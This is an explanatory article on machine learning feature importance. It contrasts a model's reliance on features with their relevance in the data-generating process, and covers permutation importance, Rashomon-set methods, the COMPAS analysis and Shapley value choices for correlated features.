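# Features that matter in the data and features a trained model uses

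## What it means for a feature to matter

In machine learning, feature importance is the degree to which an input variable matters to a prediction. A variable can matter in the world, because it carries information about the outcome or affects it. It can also matter to a particular trained model, whose output changes when the variable changes. Analysts routinely infer one kind of importance from the other. The inference is often sound, but a model may not use an informative variable, and it may depend on a variable unrelated to the outcome.

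In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used the records of 25,535 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey to train a model to predict who would die within five years. A feature is one input variable of such a model, and the features here were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. The target is the quantity the model learns to predict, here death within five years. The data-generating process is the real mechanism behind the records, which includes ageing, illness and medical care, and how the survey recruited and measured people. Nobody can write it down in full. The trained model is a much simpler formula, f, that turns four numbers about a person into a prediction, here by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results.

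Training chooses the weights using a loss, a number that grows with the error of a prediction. The usual loss is squared error, (Y − f(X))², when the target Y is a quantity. For yes-or-no targets, it is usually log loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the actual outcome. A model's risk is its average loss over the whole population. Training searches a model class (all linear formulas, say, or all decision trees up to some size) for a member with a low average loss on the sample. The trained model therefore depends on the sample, the class, the loss and the search procedure as well as on the data-generating process.

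### Reliance

Reliance is how far a particular trained model's output depends on a feature. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define its absence exactly. The model f does not rely on feature j if some function g of the other features gives the same output everywhere:

f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input x,

where x₋ⱼ stands for all the features except feature j. As a quantity, reliance is the largest change in output that one can produce by changing feature j and holding the rest fixed:

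reliance on j = max |f(x) − f(x′)|, over all pairs x, x′ that differ only in feature j.

This definition doesn't involve the target or the data-generating process, so an analyst who has the formula can determine the model's reliance on a feature without any data. For example, Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of their mortality model, so the model's reliance on it is zero, however body mass index relates to survival. Reliance can also be defined locally, as the slope ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ at one input, which can be zero for one patient and steep for another.

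### Permutation importance

The maximum in that definition may come from inputs that never occur, and it is infinite for a linear formula with unbounded inputs. Practitioners usually want an average over realistic cases. The best-known such measure is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that pool the predictions of many decision trees.

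The procedure starts with a trained model and a set of records with known outcomes. The analyst computes the average loss, then shuffles one column, so that each person keeps their own blood pressure, income and outcome but receives somebody else's age. The same model, without retraining, makes its predictions again on the scrambled records. The rise in the loss is the permutation importance of age. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write it as

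PIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

E is the average over the population, and L is the loss. X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature, which has the same distribution as the original but is independent of the target and the other features.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the measure model reliance and prefer to express it as a ratio of the two losses. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means that it has no effect on the loss. The ratio can fall below 1 if the model treats a feature as positively correlated with the target when the correlation is negative. Breiman used one random shuffle, but Fisher and colleagues average over all pairs of different records, so their estimate does not depend on a particular shuffle.

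Measuring how much a model relies on a feature requires keeping the model fixed. Another common procedure is to train one model with the feature and another without it, then compare their losses. As Fisher and colleagues point out, this does not measure how much either model relies on the feature, because the second can compensate by relying more on other features. Ewald and colleagues applied both procedures to a random forest, using a public data set of 731 days of bicycle rentals, and got two different rankings of the features.

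Permutation importance also detects reliance on a feature only where that reliance affects accuracy. If a lender's score includes a term for a trait unconnected with repayment and with every other feature, shuffling the trait replaces one set of useless numbers with another, and the average loss does not change. For example, if the model is f(x) = x₁ and the target is independent of X₁, both with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error is 2 before and after the shuffle, although the output depends entirely on x₁. Detecting this kind of reliance requires measuring the change in the predictions themselves, as some earlier work mentioned by Fisher and colleagues does. Scores of this family also do not show that a feature has an effect in the world, as *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on a software package for computing them, explicitly cautions.

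### Four kinds of relevance

Relevance is a feature's importance in the data-generating process, whatever any model does. Raskutti and colleagues separate four kinds, each with a measure that is zero when the feature is irrelevant in that sense. The measures need some notation:

- I(Xⱼ; Y) is the mutual information between the feature and the target, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning Xⱼ. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.
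- R* is the lowest risk that any model in a chosen class can reach, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest risk without feature j.
- do(Xⱼ = a) means that somebody sets the feature to the value a, as opposed to merely observing that value.
- D is any distance between probability distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

| Relevance | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | I(Xⱼ; Y) | A barometer reading, taken alone, improves a guess about tomorrow's rain. |
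| Conditional | I(Xⱼ; Y ∣ X₋ⱼ) | A blood test improves a diagnosis even when the doctor has every other result. |
| Predictive | R*₋ⱼ − R* | The best linear formula for house prices gets worse without floor area. |
| Causal | largest D between P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = a)) and P(Y ∣ do(Xⱼ = b)), over all values a, b | Raising the dose of an effective drug lowers blood pressure. |

A feature can have marginal relevance without conditional relevance. If Y = X₁ and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, then X₂ is informative about Y on its own but adds no information about Y once X₁ is known.

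Predictive relevance depends on the class of models and the loss, so a feature can be necessary for linear models but not for a neural network. The same kind of difference in risk can also describe a feature by itself. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares the risk of the best model that uses only feature j with the risk of the best constant guess, which gives a predictive counterpart to marginal relevance.

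Causal relevance is independent of the other three. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with small causal diagrams. A feature caused by the target is useful for prediction, but changing the feature does not change the target. For example, fever helps a doctor detect an infection, but a drug that only lowers the temperature does not remove the infection. Conversely, in a chain X → M → Y, where X affects Y only through M, X adds nothing to the prediction once M is among the features, yet changing X changes Y. In the paper's simulation of such a chain, a standard attribution method gave X a low score, even though intervening on X had a large effect on Y.

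### How relevance and reliance come apart

Even the best possible model may not use a relevant feature. Ewald and colleagues construct a target Y whose average is X₂ and whose spread depends on X₁, with X₁ positive. For example, X₂ could be the expected return on a share and X₁ its volatility. X₁ is informative because it determines how far Y is likely to be from its average. But predicting the average minimizes expected squared error, so the model f(x) = x₂ is optimal. This model doesn't use X₁, so the permutation importance of X₁ is zero. X₁ would be useful under a loss that scored the whole predicted distribution. A model may also not use a relevant feature because the fit is poor or because another feature already carries the same information.

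The reverse case takes two features that are copies of each other, X₁ = X₂, and a target Y independent of both, all with mean 0 and variance 1. Ewald and colleagues consider the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂. On every real record its output is 0, which happens to be the best available guess, and its squared error is 1. Shuffling x₁ breaks the match between the copies, the two terms no longer cancel, and the error rises to 3. The permutation importance is 2 for a feature that is irrelevant in every statistical sense. (It is not a suppressor either, a feature that helps by cancelling noise in another one, because here there is no useful signal to clean up.)

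Ordinary training can produce a model like this. Ewald and colleagues fitted a linear model with interactions to 7,000 simulated records in which two nearly identical features had no connection with the target. The fitted formula contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. On intact data this term is close to zero, and the model explained more than 99% of the variance in the test data. By the arithmetic of the previous example, shuffling x₁ adds about 2 × 0.36² ≈ 0.26 to the squared error through that term alone, about 25 times the model's original test error of 0.0103.

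The notions also differ when two features are perfect copies and both are informative. Let X₁ = X₂ = Y, and let the model be f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which predicts without error. Raskutti and colleagues use this case to show that a model can rely on a feature that has no conditional relevance. The output is 0 at the input (0, 0) and 1 at (2, 0), so the model relies on x₁, and by symmetry on x₂. If the variance is 1, shuffling either feature raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5. Both features have the maximum marginal relevance. Neither has conditional relevance, because the other copy already determines Y, or predictive relevance, because a model that uses only the other copy, such as f(x) = x₂, predicts just as well. The equations don't specify what causes what, so they don't determine whether either feature has causal relevance.

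The input (2, 0) never occurs in such data. The formulas (x₁ + x₂)/2, x₁ and x₂ give identical predictions on the records that do occur, so more data from the same source could not distinguish them. All three belong to the Rashomon set, the models of a given class whose error is within a small margin of the best, and how much a model relies on each feature depends on which formula training happens to return.

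With less artificial data, the gap usually comes from imperfect fit. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) reports a simulation with a yes-or-no outcome. A logistic regression suited to the problem gave a feature about the importance it had in the population, but an ordinary linear model fitted to the same kind of data could give it a materially different importance. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports experiments with known generating functions in which fitted models also often departed from those functions. An explanation method that works perfectly will report those departures, since they are part of what the model computes.

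A feature's relevance can also change, because it depends on the data-generating process. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not where the model is meant to be used, so it is relevant in one setting and irrelevant in the other.

### The exclusive-or

The examples so far involve features that duplicate one another. Independent features cause a different problem when they affect the outcome only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be two tosses of a fair coin, coded 0 and 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the tosses is 1.

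Y equals 1 with probability 1/2 whether X₁ is 0 or 1, so X₁ has zero marginal relevance. The same is true of X₂. Together, however, they determine Y completely. Given X₂, learning X₁ removes all remaining uncertainty, so its conditional relevance is as high as it can be for a yes-or-no target. Its predictive relevance is also high, at least for a class of models that can express the combination, because removing X₁ raises the best error rate from 0 to 50%. Shuffling the X₁ column also makes a perfect model wrong half of the time. An analyst who screened features one by one, by their correlation with the target, would discard both.

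Permutation importance is therefore a poor guide to marginal relevance, even for an optimal model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives counterexamples in which features independent of the target have a score above zero, and others in which features associated with the target have a score of zero because the remaining features already contain the same information about it.

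The table's measure of causal relevance is zero for X₁ here, even though flipping X₁ in any single case flips Y. The measure compares the distribution of Y when an experimenter sets X₁ to 1 for everybody with the distribution when the experimenter sets it to 0, and half of the population has Y = 1 either way. Raskutti and colleagues classify features of this type as causally relevant in their simulations, which agrees with ordinary usage but not with their own formula. The formula would match their classification if it held X₂ fixed while intervening on X₁.

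### Conditions under which the notions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove that some of these notions identify the same features under suitable assumptions. These notions can also identify the same features when the assumptions don't hold.

Reliance and conditional relevance coincide for the true function, the one that produces the target, if the features determine the target completely (no outcome noise) and the other features do not determine the one in question (no redundancy). The proof also needs some technical conditions on smoothness and on the range of the data. Neither earlier example meets both conditions. The pair of identical inputs is redundant, and the share with varying volatility has outcome noise, since a feature can affect the scatter around a prediction without affecting the prediction itself. Even when the conditions hold, the result applies to a trained model only to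 the extent that the model matches the true function.

Predictive and conditional relevance coincide if the model class is rich enough to contain the true distribution of the target given the features, and if the loss is lowest only for the true probabilities. Log loss meets the second condition, but squared error does not, because it is sensitive only to averages. If the model class is too narrow, a feature can have predictive relevance without conditional relevance. In one of Raskutti and colleagues' examples, X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, X₂ = X₁², and Y = X₂. X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known, but a linear model cannot square X₁. Removing X₂ therefore raises the model's lowest possible squared error from zero to 4/45, or about 0.09, which it reaches by always predicting 1/3.

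Marginal and causal relevance coincide when the feature's values are assigned at random. The feature and the target then cannot share a common cause, so any difference in outcomes between groups given different values is an effect of the feature. The experiment must assign every value of interest.

The link between marginal and conditional relevance is weaker. If a feature is independent of all the others and has no conditional relevance, it has no marginal relevance either. The converse is false, because each input to the exclusive-or has conditional relevance but no marginal relevance. Records like those of the mortality survey meet few of these conditions, since the outcome is noisy, waist circumference overlaps with other measurements, and ages were observed rather than assigned. Once the data are collected, the only condition an analyst can still improve is the richness of the model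 class.

### Which notion a user needs

A refused loan applicant needs to know which features the model relied on. Chen and colleagues argue that the explanation should be of the bank's particular model, since that is what turned the applicant down. Similarly, under *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of credit denial, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that relate only to the factors the system actually scored. The lender must disclose a reason such as the age of the applicant's car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

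The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reached a comparable result in a case where a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to learn which personal data the system used and how, and it may be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

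Both authorities in effect require a faithful explanation, one that correctly describes what the model computes. Such an explanation may look wrong because the model may work in an unexpected way, so Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, warns against grading explanations by whether they match human expectations. A faithful explanation also describes only the model, so an applicant who acts on it by replacing an old car might raise their score without becoming any more likely to repay.

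An auditor who checks a model for discrimination must first decide what counts as discrimination. Reliance on race is zero in any model that does not take race as an input, but as Chen and colleagues note, a model can depend on an excluded attribute implicitly, through features that correlate with it. Raskutti and colleagues show that several standard definitions of fairness are the relevance measures above with the model's prediction in place of the target. Demographic parity requires that the protected attribute have no marginal relevance to the prediction. Equalised odds requires that it have no relevance once the true outcome is known, and counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the distribution of predictions unchanged. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so saying only that it "does not use race" tells an auditor little about whether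 it discriminates.

Doctors and biologists mostly want to know which features are relevant. In Ewald and colleagues' example, a doctor with several biomarkers may want to know which are associated with a disease, which is a question of marginal relevance. Whether a patient can be spared one of the tests is a question of conditional relevance. For a biologist choosing genes to test, Chen and colleagues recommend giving credit to all the correlated genes that are informative about the outcome, because the biologist isn't interested in the particular model and many others might fit equally well.

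Raskutti and colleagues tried twelve importance methods on 461 tumour samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, each with 300 molecular measurements, and a random forest trained to tell ductal from lobular tumours. Integrated gradients, which measures reliance by adding up slopes of the model's output, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, where the predicted probability changes abruptly. A test of conditional relevance found no information in beta-catenin beyond the other measurements. The same test ranked one microRNA highly, although the model's average prediction hardly changes with it. A laboratory that could fund only one follow-up experiment would pick a different molecule depending on the method.

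Neither choice would establish causal relevance, which requires an intervention such as knocking the gene down. Raskutti and colleagues propose a stricter standard for drug development. They argue that a drug target should affect the response of interest directly, not only through other genes.

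## Correlated features and models that fit equally well

Features in real records are usually correlated. Blood pressure tends to rise with age, for example, and income with education. A model can take the information that two features share from either one, so a reliance score depends partly on how the model was trained. A different training method might produce a model that relies more on the other feature.

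The perfect copies X₁ = X₂ = Y, with mean 0 and variance 1, show how large the effect can be. Consider all models of the form

f(x) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂.

The two features are equal on every real record, so the output is wY + (1 − w)Y = Y, and the model predicts perfectly for any w. Shuffling x₁ replaces it with an independent value X̃₁, and the error becomes w(Y − X̃₁). The difference between two independent quantities of variance 1 has variance 2, so the expected squared error rises from 0 to 2w², which is the permutation importance of x₁. By the same argument, the importance of x₂ is 2(1 − w)².

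| w | Model | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | x₁ | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5x₁ − 4x₂ | 50 | 32 |

The values in the last row are large because shuffling stops the two terms from cancelling, as it did for x₁ − x₂. Since w can be any number, the importance of x₁ has no upper limit.

Overlapping features are rarely exact copies, but near-copies behave in much the same way. Suppose X₂ equals Y plus independent noise of variance 0.01. The best model is now w = 1, which uses only the clean feature. Moving to w = 0.5 raises the squared error by 0.0025, or 0.25% of the target's variance, but cuts the importance of x₁ from 2 to 0.5. If the outcome is noisy, a sample of ordinary size may be too small to detect the difference in error.

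### How Lasso and ridge penalties choose

Many training methods add a penalty for large weights to the loss. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. Every w fits the copies perfectly, so the choice between values of w depends on the penalty.

The ridge penalty is proportional to w² + (1 − w)², which is lowest at w = 0.5. Ridge therefore divides the weight equally, and each copy has an importance of 0.5. The Lasso penalty is proportional to |w| + |1 − w|. This equals 1 for every w from 0 to 1 and is larger outside that range (at w = 5 it is 9). The Lasso thus rules out large cancelling weights but doesn't distinguish between x₁ alone, x₂ alone and any mixture of the two. (Both penalties also pull the total weight slightly below 1, by an amount that vanishes as the penalty shrinks.)

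The fitting algorithm then determines which copy gets the weight. Coordinate descent, a common choice, starts with all weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time. It gives the first copy as much weight as the penalty allows. The remaining error is too small to justify any weight on the second copy, which stays at zero. If the analyst swaps the two columns, the fitted model relies on the other feature. Elastic Net adds the absolute-value and squared penalties together, and the squared part favours an equal split. This is one reason to use it on gene-expression data, where many genes rise and fall together.

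The split also depends on the features' units. If X₂ is in units that make its values ten times larger, it needs only a tenth of the weight to contribute the same amount to the prediction. The Lasso then puts all the weight on X₂, and ridge takes about 99% of the prediction from it. Analysts usually put all features on a common scale to avoid this, but the equal split that ridge then produces still comes from the penalty and the scaling, so it isn't evidence that the two features are equally relevant. Fisher and colleagues point out that the Lasso's inclusion of a feature does not indicate how much the model relies on it. Its exclusion of a feature doesn't indicate irrelevance either, since the Lasso can drop a copy of a feature it keeps.

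### The Rashomon set and model class reliance

Breiman called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues propose to study all the good models together. They start with a model class F, a reference model f_ref that sets the standard of accuracy, and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set is

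R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε},

where E[L(f)] is the model's expected loss. The reference could be a flowchart that an emergency room already uses to predict the severity of injuries, or a model trained on a separate part of the data.

Model class reliance is the lowest and highest reliance on a feature within that set:

[MCR₋, MCR₊] = [min MR(f), max MR(f)], over all f in R(ε),

where MR(f) is the permutation importance of the feature in model f, normally in its ratio form. The ratio is undefined when a model makes no errors, so the copies require the difference between the losses instead. With ε = 0 and a perfect reference model, the interval for x₁ runs from 0 to infinity in the class of all linear models. If the class admits only models whose squared weights sum to at most 1, w must lie between 0 and 1, and the interval is 0 to 2. The interval thus depends on the model class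 as well as on the data, but not on the algorithm that picks a model from the class.

To compute the interval, Fisher and colleagues treat each model as a point, with its ordinary loss on the horizontal axis and its loss after shuffling on the vertical axis. The reliance ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. They need the lowest and highest slopes among models whose ordinary loss is within the limit. They minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, which gives a line that no model in the class can lie beyond and so bounds the slope. A binary search over the weights tightens the bound.

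Finding the lower end is often no harder than ordinary training on an enlarged data set, in which each record also appears with other people's values of the feature. The upper end is harder to find because the model must do well on real records and badly on shuffled ones. Fisher and colleagues solve both problems for linear models and for kernel regression, which predicts from a record's similarity to a list of reference records. They leave neural networks as an open problem.

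If the upper end of the interval is low, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so an analyst can drop it without losing much accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class relies on it substantially. If the interval is wide and starts at no reliance, some good models don't use the feature while others depend on it heavily, so an analyst can learn little about the data from one model's score.

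Two such wide intervals do not mean that both features can be dropped. A model can do without either copy in the example, but it cannot predict at all without at least one of them. Fisher and colleagues' definition also applies to groups of features. Shuffling the two copies together, so that they still match each other, raises the squared error to 2 whatever the value of w. The interval for the pair is therefore the single value 2.

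They also define a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among records that agree on all the other features. In their example, a model predicts promotions from age and wealth, and an analyst wants to know how much it relies on information that only wealth supplies. When x₁ and x₂ are perfect copies, the conditional version is zero for every w, because swapping x₁ between records with the same x₂ changes nothing. Exact matches are rare in continuous data, so estimating the conditional version usually takes further assumptions.

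Fisher and colleagues applied model class reliance to COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Using public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they fitted kernel models to the COMPAS score for violent reoffending. They kept every model whose loss was at most about 10% above the reference model's. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the loss by 1.00 to 1.56, depending on the model. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest role in the score, smaller than that of the other three features.

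This conclusion applies to COMPAS only if the class contains a good model that relies on these features as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unrecorded proxies for them. No model in the class, accurate or not, can exceed the upper figure of 3.61, but that limit comes from the class, and COMPAS could exceed it. Fisher and colleagues also acknowledge that prior offences can act as a proxy for race where arrest rates differ between groups. Even if race has a small role given prior offences, it could have a larger one through them.

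### The Rashomon importance distribution

The set of good models, called the Rashomon set, can change a great deal from sample to sample. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated data set of 124 records. The number of decision trees in the Rashomon set ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. They measured reliance on a feature as a difference in loss, so 0 means no reliance. In one sample the reliance interval for a feature ran from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a good model can do without it. In another the interval for the same feature ran from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model has to rely on it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 overview of the field, notes that replacing a single observation can change an importance estimate.

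Donnelly and colleagues' remedy is to combine the samples. They find the Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample, compute the feature's importance in every model in the set, and record the share of models whose importance is at most k. They then average these shares over the B samples:

RIDⱼ(k) = (1/B) Σ_b [number of models in R_b with importance of feature j ≤ k] / [number of models in R_b],

where R_b is the Rashomon set for sample b. Each sample counts equally, whether it has ten good models or ten thousand. The result is a distribution, from which an analyst can read a median, a range or the share of good models that rely on the feature at all. With 738 samples, the estimated share at a given k is within 0.05 of its limiting value with 95% confidence.

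In simulations with four known generating processes, the method separated all the features that affected the target from those that did not. Four simpler methods also did so, including permutation importance in random forests once the researchers took its median over bootstrap samples. The method's larger advantage was in estimating how important each feature was. Its ranges contained the importance in the true function about 95% of the time on new data, while every alternative in that comparison almost always missed it for at least one feature.

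The team also used the method to look for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in infected cells, with data on 14,614 cells and 100 candidate variables. The gene LINC00486, which earlier work had not connected with HIV, ranked first and had positive importance in 78.4% of the good trees on average. The ordinary reliance interval for this gene included zero in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples. About a fifth of the good trees did not rely on LINC00486, and nearly every sample contained at least one such tree, so the paper goes too far in taking the result as strong evidence that good models need the gene. The 78.4% is a share of trees, so it depends on which trees the class contains, and it is not the probability that the gene is relevant.

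The theoretical link to the data-generating process assumes that models close to the true function in loss are also close to it in feature importance. This assumption can fail when one feature is a perfect copy of another. Suppose that Y is a function of X₁ alone, the importance of x₁ in the true function is 2, and the class contains every w from 0 to 1 in equal proportion. All these models have zero loss, but the median importance of x₁ among them is 0.5. Resampling doesn't help, because the two features are equal in every bootstrap sample. It only addresses instability caused by limited data.

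In 2023 the method was exact only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models (which include logistic regression). According to *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025), researchers can now also compute or approximate Rashomon sets for risk scores, sums of one-feature curves and a type of neural network that compares inputs with learned examples.

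### Disagreement between model classes

These methods usually search within one model class, although an analyst often has to choose between classes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared explanations across classes on 24 data sets with 4 to 856 features. The study trained four tree-based models (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forest) and a logistic regression on each data set, with three random seeds. It selected the test cases on which all five models made the same yes-or-no prediction, which were 68.3% of the total on average, and computed SHAP scores for each case and model. A SHAP score estimates a feature's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the features could be revealed.

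The study measured agreement by the rank correlation between two models' feature scores, where 1 means the same ranking. Over 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. On census data about income, XGBoost and logistic regression differed in at least one of their top three features for 99.5% of 200 people for whom they made the same prediction. XGBoost relied more on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied more on education, sex and age. An audit for sex discrimination might therefore raise a concern about only one of the models.

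Several features of the design make the role of the model class look larger than it may be. Two models count as equivalent if they give the same label, even if one puts the probability at 51% and the other at 99%. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the algorithms. When it applied a single method, LIME, to all the models on five data sets, the gap between classes shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. (LIME fits a simple linear formula to a model's outputs near one case, which the paper gives as the reason for the smaller gap.)

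The paper's central experiment holds the training data fixed and reports a correlation of exactly 1.000 between XGBoost models with different seeds, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings use all the records and features to build each tree, so changing the seed reproduces the same model. Another result fits the paper's title poorly, because agreement among neural networks was 0.552, barely higher than the 0.509 to 0.525 between classes. The paper attributes this to the randomness of neural network training and acknowledges it as a limitation.

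Its theorem compares the average agreement between two tree-based models with that between a tree-based model and a linear one. According to the theorem, if the true function contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the two tree-based models agree more, and the difference does not vanish with more data. The argument is that two tree-based models converge on the true function and so on the same SHAP scores, while a linear model cannot represent the interaction and must give different scores.

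This argument does not support the title. Its premise is that SHAP scores depend only on the function a model computes, so a tree-based model and a linear model that computed the same function would receive the same scores. The class matters only because it restricts which functions a model can compute. Two models in the same class can also receive different scores. For example, f(x) = x₁ and f(x) = x₂ are both linear and make identical predictions when x₁ and x₂ are copies of each other, but the usual SHAP formula for linear models gives all the credit to x₁ in the first model and to x₂ in the second.

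An interaction is also neither sufficient nor necessary for a gap. Let the true function be 10x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where each feature is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. A tree reproduces this function exactly, and the best linear model drops the last term. SHAP divides the interaction equally between the two features, so the tree's scores are 10x₁ + 0.05x₁x₂ and x₂ + 0.05x₁x₂. The linear model's scores are 10x₁ and x₂. Both models rank the features the same way for all four possible inputs, so the interaction produces no gap.

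Conversely, rankings can differ without an interaction. Suppose the true function is x₁² + x₂, where x₁ is independent of x₂ and symmetric around zero. The best linear model gives x₁ no weight, but a good tree depends on it, so their rankings often differ. The paper says that virtually every real table with correlated features meets its assumption, but correlation between features does not imply an interaction. The copies are perfectly correlated and need not interact. The inputs to the exclusive-or affect the target only through their interaction, even though they are independent.

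The measurements support the narrower conclusion that, on ordinary tabular data, replacing a tree-based model with a linear one often changes which features an explanation ranks highest, even when both models make the same prediction.

### Agreement among good models

The study proposes measuring an explanation's reliability by the average rank correlation between the SHAP scores of several models that give the same answer. When this correlation was above 0.7 for four models, a fifth model agreed with them 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The measure is therefore useful for predicting whether another model will agree. Agreement may not be evidence of relevance, though, because good models can share a mistake. Raskutti and colleagues make the general point that a finding can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance.

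Models that fit equally well can share an error that comes from their model class. Fisher and colleagues simulated increasingly curved relationships between the features and the target, and computed reliance intervals using only linear models. The intervals contained the true function's reliance at the intended rate up to moderate curvature, but missed it more often than intended beyond that. Larger samples generally made the problem worse, because the intervals narrowed around a biased value.

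Another source is a missing variable. Suppose half the cars in a fleet have an engine fault that nobody records. Cars with the fault break down 90% of the time and other cars 10% of the time, and a warning light correctly shows whether the fault is present in 90% of cars. The best model of breakdowns predicts a probability of 82% when the light is on and 18% when it is off, with a squared error of about 0.148. The best model that ignores the light has an error of 0.25. With a tolerance of 10%, every good model relies on the light, whatever the model class, if the sample is large enough. Yet the light would not improve the predictions if the records included the fault, and disconnecting it would not prevent any breakdowns.

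Fisher and colleagues reply that the reliance interval describes the true function only if some good model in the class relies on the feature to the same degree. This is a weaker condition than requiring one chosen model to be right. In their simulation, the intervals held up under more curvature than those from single models, although they were typically two to four times as wide. Even if the condition fails, a wide interval refutes the claim that every good model in the class must use a feature because one of them does.

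UNIVERSE, the method in Donnelly and colleagues' 2025 paper, accounts for missing variables. For each possible value of the missing variable, it considers the model that would predict best with the variable fixed at that value. The analyst supplies an upper limit on the error any of these fixed-value models could have on the recorded data. The method then collects all the models within that limit, which must include the fixed-value models if the class contains them, and takes the range of the feature's importance across them. It also adjusts for limited data and for the dependence of permutation importance on the distribution of the inputs. Donnelly and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the final range contains the feature's importance in the complete function with high probability.

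For the cars, the fixed-value models predict 90% for every car (as if all were faulty) or 10% for every car (as if all were sound). Each has a squared error of 0.41 on the whole fleet. A limit of 0.41 admits both models to the set, and since neither uses the light, the range correctly extends to zero. But this limit also admits many models that do worse than predicting 50% for every car, so the range is too wide to establish much about the light. With a limit below 0.25, every model in the set relies on the light, and the method repeats the original mistake. The analyst can't tell from the records which limit is right, because they don't include the fault, and so has to judge how much an unrecorded variable could matter.

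## How Shapley values divide credit among correlated features

The SHAP scores used to compare model classes estimate Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the gap between a model's output for one case and its average output. When features are correlated, the shares depend on how the analyst treats features whose values are not yet known. One treatment credits only features that the model uses, while the other can also credit a feature that is merely correlated with one of them.

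### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. His method needs a value function v, which gives the amount v(S) that each possible group S would earn without the others. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the group's earnings rise at that point. This amount depends on who has already joined, so Shapley averaged it over all possible orders. In a team of n members, the share of member j is

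φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every group S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j. With two members there are only two orders, so the first member's share is

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})],

where ∅ is the empty group.

Shapley's rule is the only one with all of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Members who always contribute equally receive equal shares, and a member who never contributes anything receives nothing. If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares in the two games.

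In an explanation of a prediction, the features take the place of the members, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. But a trained model needs a number for every feature, so the analyst has to decide what it outputs when some are unknown. Shapley's result doesn't settle this, because it holds for any value function. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several ways researchers have made this choice, and argue that the variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explanations. Raskutti and colleagues likewise note that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function.

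### Two treatments of unknown features

The two most common value functions both average the model's output over possible values of the unknown features:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]
- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) ∣ X_S = x_S]

Here x_S stands for the known values in the case being explained, and X_S̄ for the features outside S.

Suppose an analyst wants to explain the mortality prediction for an 80-year-old, and only age is known so far. To compute the interventional value, the analyst sets the age of everyone in the survey to 80, leaves their other measurements alone, and averages the model's predictions. Some of the resulting records combine an age of 80 with the blood pressure of a 20-year-old. To compute the observational value, the analyst averages only over people who really are 80, whose blood pressures are typical of that age. The interventional value therefore ignores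 the relationship between known and unknown features that the observational value preserves. If the features are independent, the two values are equal.

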